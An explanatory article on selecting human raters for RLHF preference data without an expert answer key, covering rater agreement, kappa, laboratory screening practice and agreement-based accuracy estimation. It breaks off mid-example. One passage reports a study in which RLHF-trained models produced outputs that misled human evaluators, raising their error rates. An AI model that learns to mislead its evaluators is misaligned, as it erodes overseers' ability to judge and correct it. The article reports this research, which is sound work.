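# Selecting human raters for preference data without expert ground truth

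## How raters shape preference training, and why an answer key is often missing

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models, chiefly the language models behind chatbots, on people's judgments of which outputs are better. Developers use it for qualities that people recognise easily but struggle to write down as rules, such as helpfulness or tone. The people who judge are called raters, though research papers also call them annotators, labelers, workers or teachers. In the basic task, called a preference comparison, a rater reads two outputs to the same prompt and picks the better one. A training run uses many thousands of these comparisons.

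Raters differ in knowledge, care and taste, so the trained model depends partly on whom the developer asked. If the developer had an answer key, meaning a set of comparisons labeled by an expert whose judgment counts as correct, they could test each rater against it and keep the best. For much of the work no key exists, and the developer has little to go on except the raters' answers and how often those answers match. The central question of rater selection is how far agreement between raters can substitute for the key.

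### From a prompt to a trained model

RLHF starts with a language model that can already follow instructions, usually because it has learned to imitate example answers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the rest of the process into four steps. First, raters compare or rank the model's outputs. If several raters judged the same outputs, the developer combines their answers into a consensus label, usually by majority vote. The developer then trains a reward model to predict which outputs people prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly more often. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, but they depend on raters just as much.

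A real comparison from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models, illustrates the steps. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), uses it as a running example. A user asked who the South African president was. The model Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, since political positions change. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer.

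That choice becomes one row of training data: the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one. The reward model is typically a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. Suppose that before training it scores the Zuma answer 0.4 and the Ramaphosa answer 0.1 (both numbers are invented). The formula in the next part converts that gap into a 43% chance that a rater would pick Ramaphosa. The rater did pick Ramaphosa, so training raises that answer's score and lowers the other's. Once the Ramaphosa answer leads by 1.5, the predicted chance is 82%, and the training penalty (the negative logarithm of that chance) has fallen from 0.85 to 0.20.

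From then on, the reward model replaces the raters. The language model generates answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. A penalty keeps the language model near its starting point, because a model that drifts too far can exploit the reward model's weaknesses. Nothing in this process checks whether the rater was right. If the rater had believed that Zuma, who left office in 2018, was still president, the same procedure would have taught the reward model to favour the wrong name.

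A single rater can influence a large share of the training data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, describes a team of about 40 contractors and a reward-model dataset of about 33,000 training prompts. If each prompt went to one contractor and they shared the work evenly, each contractor ranked the outputs for more than 800 prompts. The contractors ranked four to nine outputs at a time. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, and each output appears in eight of them, so misjudging one output can distort eight comparisons. OpenAI's researchers found that pairs from the same ranking were highly correlated, and that the reward model overfitted when they shuffled the pairs together as if they were separate data. They therefore trained on all the pairs from a prompt as one unit.

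### The Bradley–Terry model and the rationality parameter

The Bradley–Terry model, which many papers on reward learning call the Boltzmann model, is the standard formula for turning scores into choices. It assumes that each output has a hidden quality and that the chance of a rater preferring one output to another depends only on the difference in quality. Raters mostly get clear cases right and often misjudge close ones.

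In its usual form the model has no place for differences between raters. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, point out that almost all deployed systems treat the pooled answers of a large and varied group as the answers of one person with fixed reliability. They instead give each rater a rationality parameter, β. If r(A) and r(B) are the true qualities of two outputs, a rater with parameter β picks A with probability

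P(A over B) = e^(β·r(A)) / (e^(β·r(A)) + e^(β·r(B))) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·(r(A) − r(B))))

A rater with β = 0 chooses at random. If response A is better by one unit, a rater with β = 0.5 picks it 62% of the time, and a rater with β = 2 picks it 88% of the time. If the gap is only a quarter of a unit, the rater with β = 2 also picks A 62% of the time, the same as the weaker rater on the easier pair. A rater's share of correct answers therefore depends on both the rater's skill (β) and the difficulty of the comparisons they received.

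The formula's predictions depend only on the product of β and the quality gap, so doubling every rater's β and halving every gap leaves them unchanged. Choices alone can therefore show that one rater is more reliable than another, but the scale of β is arbitrary. Since β cannot be negative, the model also cannot represent a rater who is wrong more often than chance. It treats errors as random, so it does not fit someone who reliably prefers the more confident of two answers, whether or not that answer is right.

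A rater's reliability also varies by subject, and a single β per rater averages over those differences. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) let β vary with the comparison as well as the rater. They cite an early summarization project in which some raters trained on Reddit posts and others on CNN news stories, and so became specialists.

### Accuracy, agreement and kappa

Accuracy is the share of comparisons with a correct answer that a rater gets right. Agreement is the share of comparisons on which two raters, or a rater and a consensus label, give the same answer. Raters can agree and still be inaccurate. For example, two raters who wrongly think Zuma is South Africa's president will probably agree on a comparison that depends on that fact, but both will be wrong.

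Raters also agree by luck. Two people flipping coins over pairs of outputs would match half the time. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two raters judge the same 200 pairs and agree on 154 (77%). One picks the left-hand output 140 times (70%) and the other 120 times (60%). If their choices were independent, both would pick the left output on 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of pairs and the right on 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%, so chance agreement is 54%. Kappa is then (0.77 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.50. If both raters had chosen each side equally often, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 77% would have given a kappa of 0.54.

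The correction for chance agreement matters most when tasks have different numbers of options. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) recounts an early OpenAI project in which researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time on four-way choices. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes a later OpenAI project in which researchers agreed 73% of the time on two-way choices. If raters use all the options equally often, chance agreement is 25% for the first project and 50% for the second, and the corrected figures are almost identical, at 0.47 and 0.46.

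### How laboratories have chosen raters

In that four-way project, the paid raters matched the researchers 38% of the time on one task and 46% on the other. Corrected for chance in the same way, these figures are 0.17 and 0.28, far below the researchers' agreement with one another. OpenAI's next teams worked much more closely with their raters, giving them onboarding, detailed instructions and a shared chat room for questions.

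In the summarization project, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, at least as often as the researchers agreed with one another. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* also shows that the researchers were an inconsistent standard. They agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 80% on the easiest, and reached about 95% only when they discussed the cases. Taking the most common answer of three raters raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%.

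For InstructGPT, OpenAI screened candidates before hiring them. It used four criteria:

- agreement with the researchers on which texts contained sensitive content, such as toxic, sexual or political material;
- agreement with the researchers on the ranking of model outputs;
- the quality of the candidate's own answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7;
- the candidate's own account of the topics and cultural groups for which they could recognise sensitive speech.

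OpenAI used soft cut-offs of 75% for both agreement tests and 6 out of 7 for the written answers, and made the final choice by judgment. Half the test measured how closely candidates' judgments matched those of OpenAI's staff. The screened raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, less than the 77.3% for a separate group hired from the same vendors without screening. These figures don't show which group judged better, because OpenAI had no independent answer key for either.

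Freedman and colleagues say raters and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time across three early projects, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. The range is a useful rough guide, but it mixes disagreement between raters and researchers with disagreement among raters. The low end, from the summarization project, does compare raters with researchers, but InstructGPT's figure of about 27% compares raters with each other. The high end corresponds to 63% agreement at Anthropic, which Lodoen and Orchard (2025) describe in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* as agreement among raters. They add that Anthropic chose people who wrote well, on the theory that good writers would also be good judges, and that Menick and colleagues relied on a "super group" of raters whose answers closely matched those of experts.

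Much less information is public about current practice. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, last revised in September 2026, Lambert (2026) calls collecting preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process. According to Lambert, no open model yet comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. Laboratories often buy comparisons from data vendors, who recruit and manage the raters and so make many of the decisions about who does the rating, out of public view. The two sides agree on long written instructions, and the data arrives in weekly batches. In a small contract, worth about $500,000 over six weeks, the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than of later ones for poor quality, while both sides adjust.

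Academic papers don't disclose much more. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,603 papers on language technology published between 2018 and 2025. The papers often reported how annotators were recruited, but frequently left out their training, their pay and the actual agreement values. Reporting improved over the period.

AI models have taken over part of the raters' work. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs from about $1 to more than $10, while one from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. AI has largely replaced people in writing example answers. AI judges also do most of the scoring in evaluations, though people still supply the tests and the correct answers. In academic studies, AI preference labels do about as well as human ones, yet the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage,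 and NVIDIA has combined human comparisons with AI feedback. Some research supports sending the difficult comparisons to people and the rest to an AI judge.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. If that is right, an AI judge's consistency is poor evidence that it is accurate, and a rater's agreement with the judge is poor evidence that the rater is accurate. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) reports a small test in which 209 pairs were labelled better, same or worse. Highly educated in-house raters with repeated training matched the AI labels 64% of the time, while raters hired from the general public matched them 44% of the time. The gap shows that recruitment and training change the answers, but not that the in-house raters were more often right, since they and the AI may have favoured the same style.

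### Why the key is missing

Cost is the most obvious obstacle. Kunilovskaya and colleagues checked their audit against a hand-labelled set of 41 papers, which cost about €6,300 in staff time, or roughly €150 a paper. The twelve labellers included professors and doctoral students, but they still disagreed. Before they resolved their differences, their agreement was 0.585 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure related to kappa. An expert key often requires several experts and a procedure for resolving their disputes, which raises the price.

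Sometimes qualified raters are unavailable even to buyers who can afford them. Lambert reports that buyers must book raters for mathematics and programming weeks ahead. Some questions fall between specialisms, so every rater in the pool is weak on them. Daniels-Koch and Freedman include such gaps in their model. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, starts from the case of a model that knows more about the task than any of the people judging it.

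For questions of taste and value, however, more expertise may not produce an answer. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a user who feels tired, cannot concentrate and asks a chatbot why. A good reply should be accurate, refer the user to a professional and avoid causing alarm. A rater who puts accuracy first may prefer a reply that lists the serious possibilities, while one who cares most about keeping the user calm may prefer gentle reassurance. A doctor can judge which statements are medically sound, but medical training does not settle how much alarm is acceptable for the sake of accuracy, so two doctors could rank the replies differently without either making a mistake.

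Other outputs have a correct verdict that nobody can reach in the time available. AISI gives the example of computer code that a judge cannot evaluate just by reading it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured this problem on tasks whose answers the researchers knew. Evaluators judged outputs from a model before and after RLHF. On question answering, the error rate rose after RLHF for 71% of evaluators when the training reward was specific to the task and for 76% when it was general. On programming, it rose for 90%. Lack of effort does not explain the question-answering result, because evaluators used their full three minutes in both conditions. Training on human approval had made the outputs harder for people to judge, which suggests that a rater's accuracy on an older model's outputs may not hold for a newer model's.

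When an answer key is missing because of cost, a shortage of experts or the difficulty of the task, a correct answer still exists, so each rater has a true accuracy that agreement among raters might help to estimate. When raters weigh values differently, accuracy may have no meaning, and what agreement measures depends on what the developer asked them to judge.

Comparisons without an answer key probably also make up a growing share of what laboratories ask people to judge. Where software can check an answer, as in much of mathematics and programming, developers now train models directly on the result, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. According to Lambert, preference training is largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to measure.

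### Whom to ask, how often, and whom to drop

A developer without an answer key still has to decide which rater gets each comparison, how many each rater gets and which raters to remove. Freedman and colleagues formalize the problem by giving each rater a reliability β and a price. At every step, the system either queries a chosen rater or acts on what it has learned so far. An expensive expert may be worth several cheap raters on one comparison but not worth the money on the next. They assume that all raters share the same underlying preferences and differ only in how reliably they express them.

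Deciding how often to ask raters includes deciding how many should judge the same pair. Agreement can be measured only when at least two do, but each repeated judgment uses money that could have paid for a judgment of a new pair. At $3 a judgment, $30,000 buys one judgment each on 10,000 pairs, with no measure of agreement, or three judgments each on about 3,300 pairs. Adaptive schemes spread the spending over time. Bandit methods, for example, balance trying little-known raters against relying on those who look best so far.

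Removing raters is the most delicate decision. One of the design choices Coyne lists is whether to remove raters who give too many unexpected answers. Without an answer key, an answer can be unexpected only because it differs from other raters' answers, the developer's own view or a model's prediction. A rule meant to remove careless raters can therefore also remove the only rater who noticed an error.

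Choosing raters well can greatly improve results, at least in simulation. Daniels-Koch and Freedman trained simulated control systems on feedback from four artificial raters, each an expert in a different region of the task. On a walking task, choosing raters at random gave an average final reward of 259, while sending every comparison to the rater with the highest β gave 890. On a pole-balancing task, the average rose from 396 to 756, though results varied widely between runs. The program that assigned the comparisons had direct access to each rater's β. With real people β is hidden, so a developer without an answer key has to infer it from the raters' answers.

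## Deciding what a good rater is

In the walking-task simulation, the task itself defined a good rater as one who preferred the movement that earned more reward. A developer who hires people has to choose a definition before judging them. The same person may be excellent at predicting what the company's researchers would say, poor at spotting faulty code, and an ordinary member of the public, so no single score can rank raters for all the jobs a developer might give them.

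### Extension, evidence and authority

Coyne distinguishes three reasons for giving weight to a rater's answer, and calls them the extension, evidence and authority models.

In the extension model, raters apply the designers' own judgment to more cases than the designers have time for. A good rater predicts what the designers would have chosen. If a rater disagrees with the designers, the rater is wrong by definition and can be overruled. Disagreement with other raters is only indirect evidence of error. If most raters have understood the designers, one who disagrees with the majority probably hasn't. InstructGPT's researchers screened raters for agreement with staff, which fits this model, and wrote that they were aligning the AI to their own preferences.

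In the evidence model, raters tell the designers something the designers don't already know, such as whether a medication dose is correct. A good rater here has relevant knowledge. People who know the answer tend to give the same one, so disagreement with other raters is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove a mistake.

Raters can also provide evidence of what a community thinks, such as whether people would find a joke offensive. In that case, the most important requirement is that the raters as a group resemble the community. If 30% of the community would object to the joke, about 30% of the raters should object too, and a developer who removed those raters for disagreeing with the majority would falsify the result.

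In the authority model, raters have the authority to decide because of who they are. Their answers count as votes do, whether or not they are likely to be correct. Coyne compares such raters to a "mini-legislature", a random or representative group whose decisions the developer has agreed to respect. A rater who disagrees with the others is not at fault, just as a voter in the minority is not. One objection is that the developer hires the raters and writes the questions, so the raters can't have any real authority. Coyne replies that governments also set up independent agencies and then let them make decisions.

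Some of these models conflict. If designers choose raters who agree with them, those raters cannot also speak for the public. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, except when the designers simply want the AI to be right. In that case, they should look for raters who know the subject, not raters who resemble them. Evidence and authority combine more easily. For example, people accept a jury's verdict partly because juries tend to find the truth and partly because of how the court selects them.

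Raters need to know whose standard to apply, and instructions often leave this out. OpenAI told the InstructGPT raters to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but not whose standard to use. Coyne suspects that such vagueness partly explains why raters disagree so often.

An experiment by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, shows how much instructions matter. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

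| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Because the groups were random, the gap probably comes from the guidelines rather than the quality of the raters. A developer who compares two data vendors by kappa may therefore be comparing their guidelines. The high kappa also shows only that raters applied the guidelines in the same way, not that the guidelines define hate speech well. Röttger and colleagues argue that when a developer asks for personal views, kappa can at best measure how subjective the task is, not how well the raters did.

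### A hidden bug, a tone of voice and a question about harm

Suppose two programs calculate a shop's average daily sales for a month. Program A is tidy and well explained but leaves out the last day. Program B is plain and correct. Four raters prefer A, while a fifth runs both programs and prefers B. This is a question of fact, so the fifth rater is the best, although scoring raters by agreement with the majority would rank that rater last. The fifth rater is also the best under the extension model if the designers want working code, even if they would have picked A themselves after a quick look. The authority model does not apply here, because a vote cannot make a wrong average correct.

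Care and motivation don't make up for missing expertise. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, showed ten marketing and sales professionals an AI's explanations of eight data analyses. They warned participants on every task that the AI often made mistakes, and promised a bonus to the three who did best. Participants found some real flaws, but all ten missed several that could have led to bad business decisions. Measuring agreement between participants would not have exposed those flaws, because everyone missed them. In one task, five of the ten noticed that the AI had tested only $1,000 when it had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200. Eight of nine noticed in a second survey, which set out the AI's method in clear steps. Participants never saw the code, so they could not have found a bug in it.

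Suppose a user asks how to reset a password, and one reply is bubbly while the other is neutral. Neither tone is more correct. Coyne recommends the extension model for style, mainly because the company owns the product and has an interest in how it talks to people. Under this model, a good rater can predict the company's choice, whatever their own taste. This works only if the company has made a choice. In OpenAI's summarization project, researchers agreed with one another far more often after discussing the cases, so designers should probably settle their differences before using their labels to test anyone else.

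If the company instead wants to know which tone its customers like, it needs a sample of customers, and the useful result is the percentage who prefer each tone, not a single winner. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset of such personal opinions, Community Alignment, for which 3,603 people in five countries were told to rank replies by their own thoughts and feelings. A rater who disagreed with everyone else may still have followed those instructions perfectly.

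Harm is harder to place. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, asked 100 people to rate how harmful 150 requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. Disagreement was greatest for requests in the middle and upper part of the range. One contested request asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. Imagine that one reply summarises the literature and another declines and offers support. A developer could ask raters at least four different questions about this pair:

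- Which reply fits the company's policy? A good rater knows the policy.
- Which reply is more likely to lead to injury? Good raters include clinicians and people with experience of self-harm. Coyne notes that outsiders often fail to foresee harms, which favours a varied group.
- What would the community find acceptable? The raters should be a fair sample of it.
- Should the AI be allowed to answer? A representative group decides, and the company accepts the result.

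Where reasonable people keep disagreeing and no independent standard settles the matter, Coyne considers both extension and authority defensible. Extension keeps responsibility with the company, while authority answers the complaint that a few employees should not decide for everyone. Companies that consult the public may still keep the decision for themselves. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked replies to value-laden prompts by their own preference. OpenAI used the rankings as evidence, comparing them with its written rules for model behaviour. It then adopted some of the resulting proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility.

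A representative sample is also hard to define. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, while raters who were male, liberal or more educated gave lower ones. Yet raters' traits alone explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, and about 7% when the researchers included combinations of traits. These figures are low partly because most of the variation lay between requests, not between people. Even so, a panel with the right mix of ages and politics may not reproduce the community's spread of views on a particular request.

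### What changes if outputs have no true quality

AISI's research agenda assumes that outputs have an "in-theory knowable ground truth quality", even if nobody can see it immediately. This applies the evidence model to facts, in the difficult case where the AI knows more than the raters. Under this assumption, "systematic error" has a clear meaning, and researchers can judge a remedy by whether it brings the final answer closer to the truth. AISI proposes remedies such as giving more weight to confident raters and letting raters discuss a case before they answer.

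The assumption suits the sales program and perhaps the question about injury, but not the choice of tone. Without the assumption, accuracy is undefined, and a rater with a low estimated β may have steady but unusual tastes rather than be unreliable. The consensus label also becomes the result of a vote rather than an estimate, so the developer has to justify who was allowed to vote.

When a question is a matter of taste, adding raters doesn't bring the developer closer to a right answer. Suppose 5,200 of 10,000 raters prefer reply A to reply B. If there is a correct answer, and each rater judges independently and is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, A is almost certainly better. If the question is one of taste, the same count means that 48% of raters prefer B.

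*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI's original account of its project with four-way choices, says that the comparisons had no unambiguous ground truth, especially when two outputs were similar. Similar outputs made up much of the training data, and the low agreement made it harder for the vendor to control quality. The paper also warns against having the same raters judge the finished AI, because good marks would show that the AI had learned to satisfy those raters, but not that their judgments had captured what mattered.

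### Whether an answer expresses a preference at all

Even without a correct answer, a developer can check whether a rater has a view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on decades of survey research showing that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. They sort raters' responses into four types, with examples from PRISM, where some people rated the same reply to the same prompt more than once on a 100-point scale:

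- No real attitude: one person rated a standard greeting in reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers would exclude such answers or give them less weight.
- A preference made up on the spot: one person gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and later evasive. The researchers would improve the question and interpret the answers with caution.
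- A measurement artefact: an AI merely repeated the user's words, and the same person rated the reply 47 and 1. The remedy is to fix the task or screen out inattentive raters.
- A genuine preference: the rater has a real view, which usually stays stable over time and across wordings. The developer can train on it.

Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where a rater's scores for an identical prompt and reply differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as showing no real attitude, 14 as preferences made up on the spot, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. The sample contained only inconsistent answers, so it excluded stable preferences and doesn't show how common each type is among all answers. The classification also relied on the researchers' judgment. For example, the three scores for a greeting could have come from a rater who misunderstood the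 scale.

Raters can also judge the same request differently when its wording changes. In the PluriHarms data, 16.7% of paired ratings on requests with equivalent meanings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a close paraphrase. Inattention doesn't fully explain these differences, because they persisted among people who had passed attention checks. Raters' backgrounds barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so a developer has to repeat some questions to find out. However, removing inconsistent raters also changes which requests count as harmful.

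Some inconsistency is legitimate. A person who picks reply A three times out of four may have a weak preference for it, which the Bradley–Terry model can represent as a small gap in quality. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reading for some preferences that people form on the spot, but they worry that the same formula would fit a person whose choice depends on the wording of the request, and a reward model should not learn from wording.

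Consistency tests also miss raters who consistently misunderstand the question. Suppose the developer asks which reply is more "helpful", meaning which gives the user more practical steps, and a rater takes the word to mean "more comforting". When the developer repeats 40 comparisons a month later, the rater makes the same choice on 38 of them, or 95%. But if the more comforting reply is the less practical one in 16 of the 40 pairs, the rater gives the intended answer only about 60% of the time (these numbers are invented). The test can't detect the misreading because it only compares the rater's answers with their own earlier ones, which the misreading affected equally.

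Agreement with other raters won't expose the misreading either if many of them share it. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters about how they understood the criteria, or testing statistically whether particular questions work differently for different groups. A developer could also include pairs in which one reply is more comforting and the other more practical. If an ambiguous word caused the misreading, the developer should clarify the instruction rather than replace the rater. If the developer only asked which reply the rater prefers, comfort is a valid reason for choosing one.

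### Why raters disagree

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, sorts the causes into those in the material, the task design and the raters. For preference comparisons, the most detailed evidence comes from *Diverging Preferences* (2025), in which Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual answers behind two datasets that had previously published only combined labels. MultiPref had four raters for each of 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2 had three to five for each of 12,000. Raters disagreed about which reply was better on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting cases where every preference was slight. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

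The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and recorded possible reasons the raters disagreed. A pair could have more than one reason, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Artistic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
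| One reply refuses on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| One reply says the AI is unable to do it | 4% | 4% |
| One reply complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Factual errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements between raters come from individual taste rather than mistakes, and that more than 75% involve factors such as length, complexity or an unclear request. In one disputed pair of replies, both answered whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one in 356 words and the other in 53. In another, a user asked the AI to pretend to be a database server, and one reply described what such a server does while the other acted the part.

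The evidence supports this only in part. The researchers inferred the causes from the text without asking the raters, and agreement on their classifications had a kappa of just under 0.6. Two replies can also differ in length without that being why anyone preferred one of them. Mistakes contributed to up to a quarter of the disputes, and some are hard to spot. Still, a developer who treats every dissenting answer as a mistake will often be wrong.

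*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) collected reasons directly from raters. Participants scored ready-made criteria for a good answer and could add their own, which gave about 15,000 usable criteria for 986 value-laden prompts. Some of the criteria contradict each other. For a question about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the AI should leave out religious commentary, and another is that it should explain the Islamic context. Scores based on the criteria predicted individual choices between new replies a little over 60% of the time, so the stated reasons explain only part of what people choose.

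Majority labels hide disagreement among raters. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models favoured one reply about as strongly on disputed pairs as on pairs where raters agreed. An AI judge also picked a winner in 74% of the disputed MultiPref pairs and 73% of the agreed ones. Matching the judge on a disputed pair is therefore weak evidence of a rater's quality.

A developer who wants to keep differences of taste still has to catch careless raters. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a statistical model that estimates each rater's competence while preserving genuine disagreement. Coyne recommends collecting separate ratings for qualities such as accuracy, tone and offensiveness, rather than one overall rating, and choosing raters for each. This costs more, and someone must still decide how much each quality counts. The table shows which signals suit each purpose.

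| Purpose of the ratings | How to select raters | Does disagreement with other raters count against them? |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the designers' judgment or policy | Agreement with labels that the designers have settled among themselves | Only if the designers side with the others; it may also reveal unclear guidelines |
| Establish a fact | Relevant expertise and accuracy on expert labels; without these, agreement among independent raters, used with caution | It is a reason to investigate, not to remove |
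| Learn what a community prefers | Resemblance of the group to the community, plus checks for attention and consistency | No |
| Let a group decide | Random or representative selection, plus checks that members understood the question | No |

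## Estimating a rater's accuracy from agreement alone

If a comparison has a correct answer, raters who usually find it will usually agree with one another, while a rater who guesses will match them only about half the time. Agreement therefore gives some information about accuracy, even without an answer key. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to extract that information from medical records, where several observers may have recorded a patient's answer differently and no one knows which version is true. Later researchers adapted the idea to crowdsourcing, and then to comparisons of AI outputs.

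On a question of taste, the same methods still give each rater a score, but the score only measures how close the rater is to the prevailing taste.

### From accuracy to agreement

Suppose one rater is right with probability p and another with probability q. A two-way choice has only one wrong answer, so the raters agree when both are right or both are wrong.

To calculate how often that happens, the methods assume conditional independence: once the correct answer is fixed, one rater's mistake says nothing about the other's. The chance that both are right is then pq, and the chance that both are wrong is (1 − p)(1 − q). Their agreement, a, is the sum:

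a = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Doubling both sides and subtracting 1 gives a more useful form:

2a − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

A rater who is right with probability p has an edge over guessing of 2p − 1. This edge is 0 for someone who flips a coin, 1 for someone who is always right, and negative for someone who is wrong more often than right. If two raters agree with probability a, then 2a − 1 is the product of their edges.

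If both raters choose each option half the time, 2a − 1 is also their kappa. Two raters who are each 80% accurate have edges of 0.6, so their kappa is only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which looks poor despite their accuracy.

Conditional independence is a strong assumption. It fails if both raters are swayed by the same confident tone, because they then tend to make mistakes on the same items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that the errors of ten AI judges overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent to only about 3.5 independent judges.

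### Three raters are enough

The agreement rate between two raters is not enough to determine how accurate each one is. If Ana and Ben agree 74% of the time, Ana could be 90% accurate and Ben 80%, or the other way round. Adding a third rater, Carla, makes it possible to solve for all three accuracies, because the three pairs of raters give three equations.

Suppose the true accuracies are 0.9 for Ana, 0.8 for Ben and 0.7 for Carla. Their edges are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4.

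| Pair | Product of edges | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Ana and Carla | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | 0.66 |
| Ben and Carla | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 0.62 |

A developer sees only the last column, but can work backwards. Doubling each agreement and subtracting 1 recovers the products. Multiplying the two products that involve Ana and dividing by the one that doesn't cancels out Ben and Carla:

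(0.48 × 0.32) / 0.24 = 0.64

This is the square of Ana's edge, so her edge is 0.8 and her accuracy is (1 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.9. The same steps give accuracies of 0.8 for Ben and 0.7 for Carla. *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence* (Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran, 2014) derives an equivalent formula for error rates and adds confidence intervals.

The square root also has a negative solution. Edges of −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4 give the same three products, so accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 fit the data just as well. More agreement data cannot distinguish the two solutions, because reversing every hidden correct answer turns each good rater into an equally bad one without changing any recorded choices.

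The developer therefore has to assume that the raters are better than chance on average. A single worse-than-chance rater in a good pool is not a problem, because that rater will disagree with the others and get a negative edge. Joglekar and colleagues make the stronger assumption that every rater has an error rate below one half. The weaker assumption is usually reasonable for a whole dataset, but it can fail on a subset, such as comparisons in which the wrong reply is more persuasive.

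Three raters are too few to test conditional independence, because three unknowns can fit almost any three agreement rates. Sometimes the formula gives an impossible answer, which is a warning that the assumption may not hold. If Ana agreed with each of the others 90% of the time while they agreed with each other only 60% of the time, the formula would give Ana an edge of about 1.8, when the maximum is 1. Adding a fourth rater, Dev, makes a proper check possible. Ana and Ben's product times Carla and Dev's should equal Ana and Carla's times Ben and Dev's. A large mismatch means that some raters share errors, but a match doesn't prove that they don't. If all four raters judged length instead of correctness, the check could succeed and the formula would return their accuracy at picking the longer reply.

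For larger pools, *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) uses the covariance between every pair of raters. Under conditional independence, each covariance is the product of two numbers, one for each rater. Sorting raters by these numbers ranks them by balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy when the first option is correct and their accuracy when the second is. As before, agreement alone doesn't determine the sign of the numbers, so the ranking could be reversed.

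### The Dawid–Skene model

Without ground truth, a developer knows neither the correct answers nor the raters' accuracies, but could estimate either from the other. Dawid and Skene's method starts with a rough guess, then alternates between estimating each rater's mistakes from the current answers and using the raters' estimated accuracies to work out which answers are probably correct. This procedure is called expectation-maximisation (EM).

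We can do one round by hand for Ana, Ben and Carla. Suppose they judge 100 pairs and their answers exactly match the proportions expected from their accuracies. All three agree on 51 pairs. Ana disagrees with the other two on 11, Ben on 15 and Carla on 23.

We start by treating the majority answer as correct. Ana matches it on 89 pairs, Ben on 85 and Carla on 77, so the first estimates of their accuracies are 0.89, 0.85 and 0.77.

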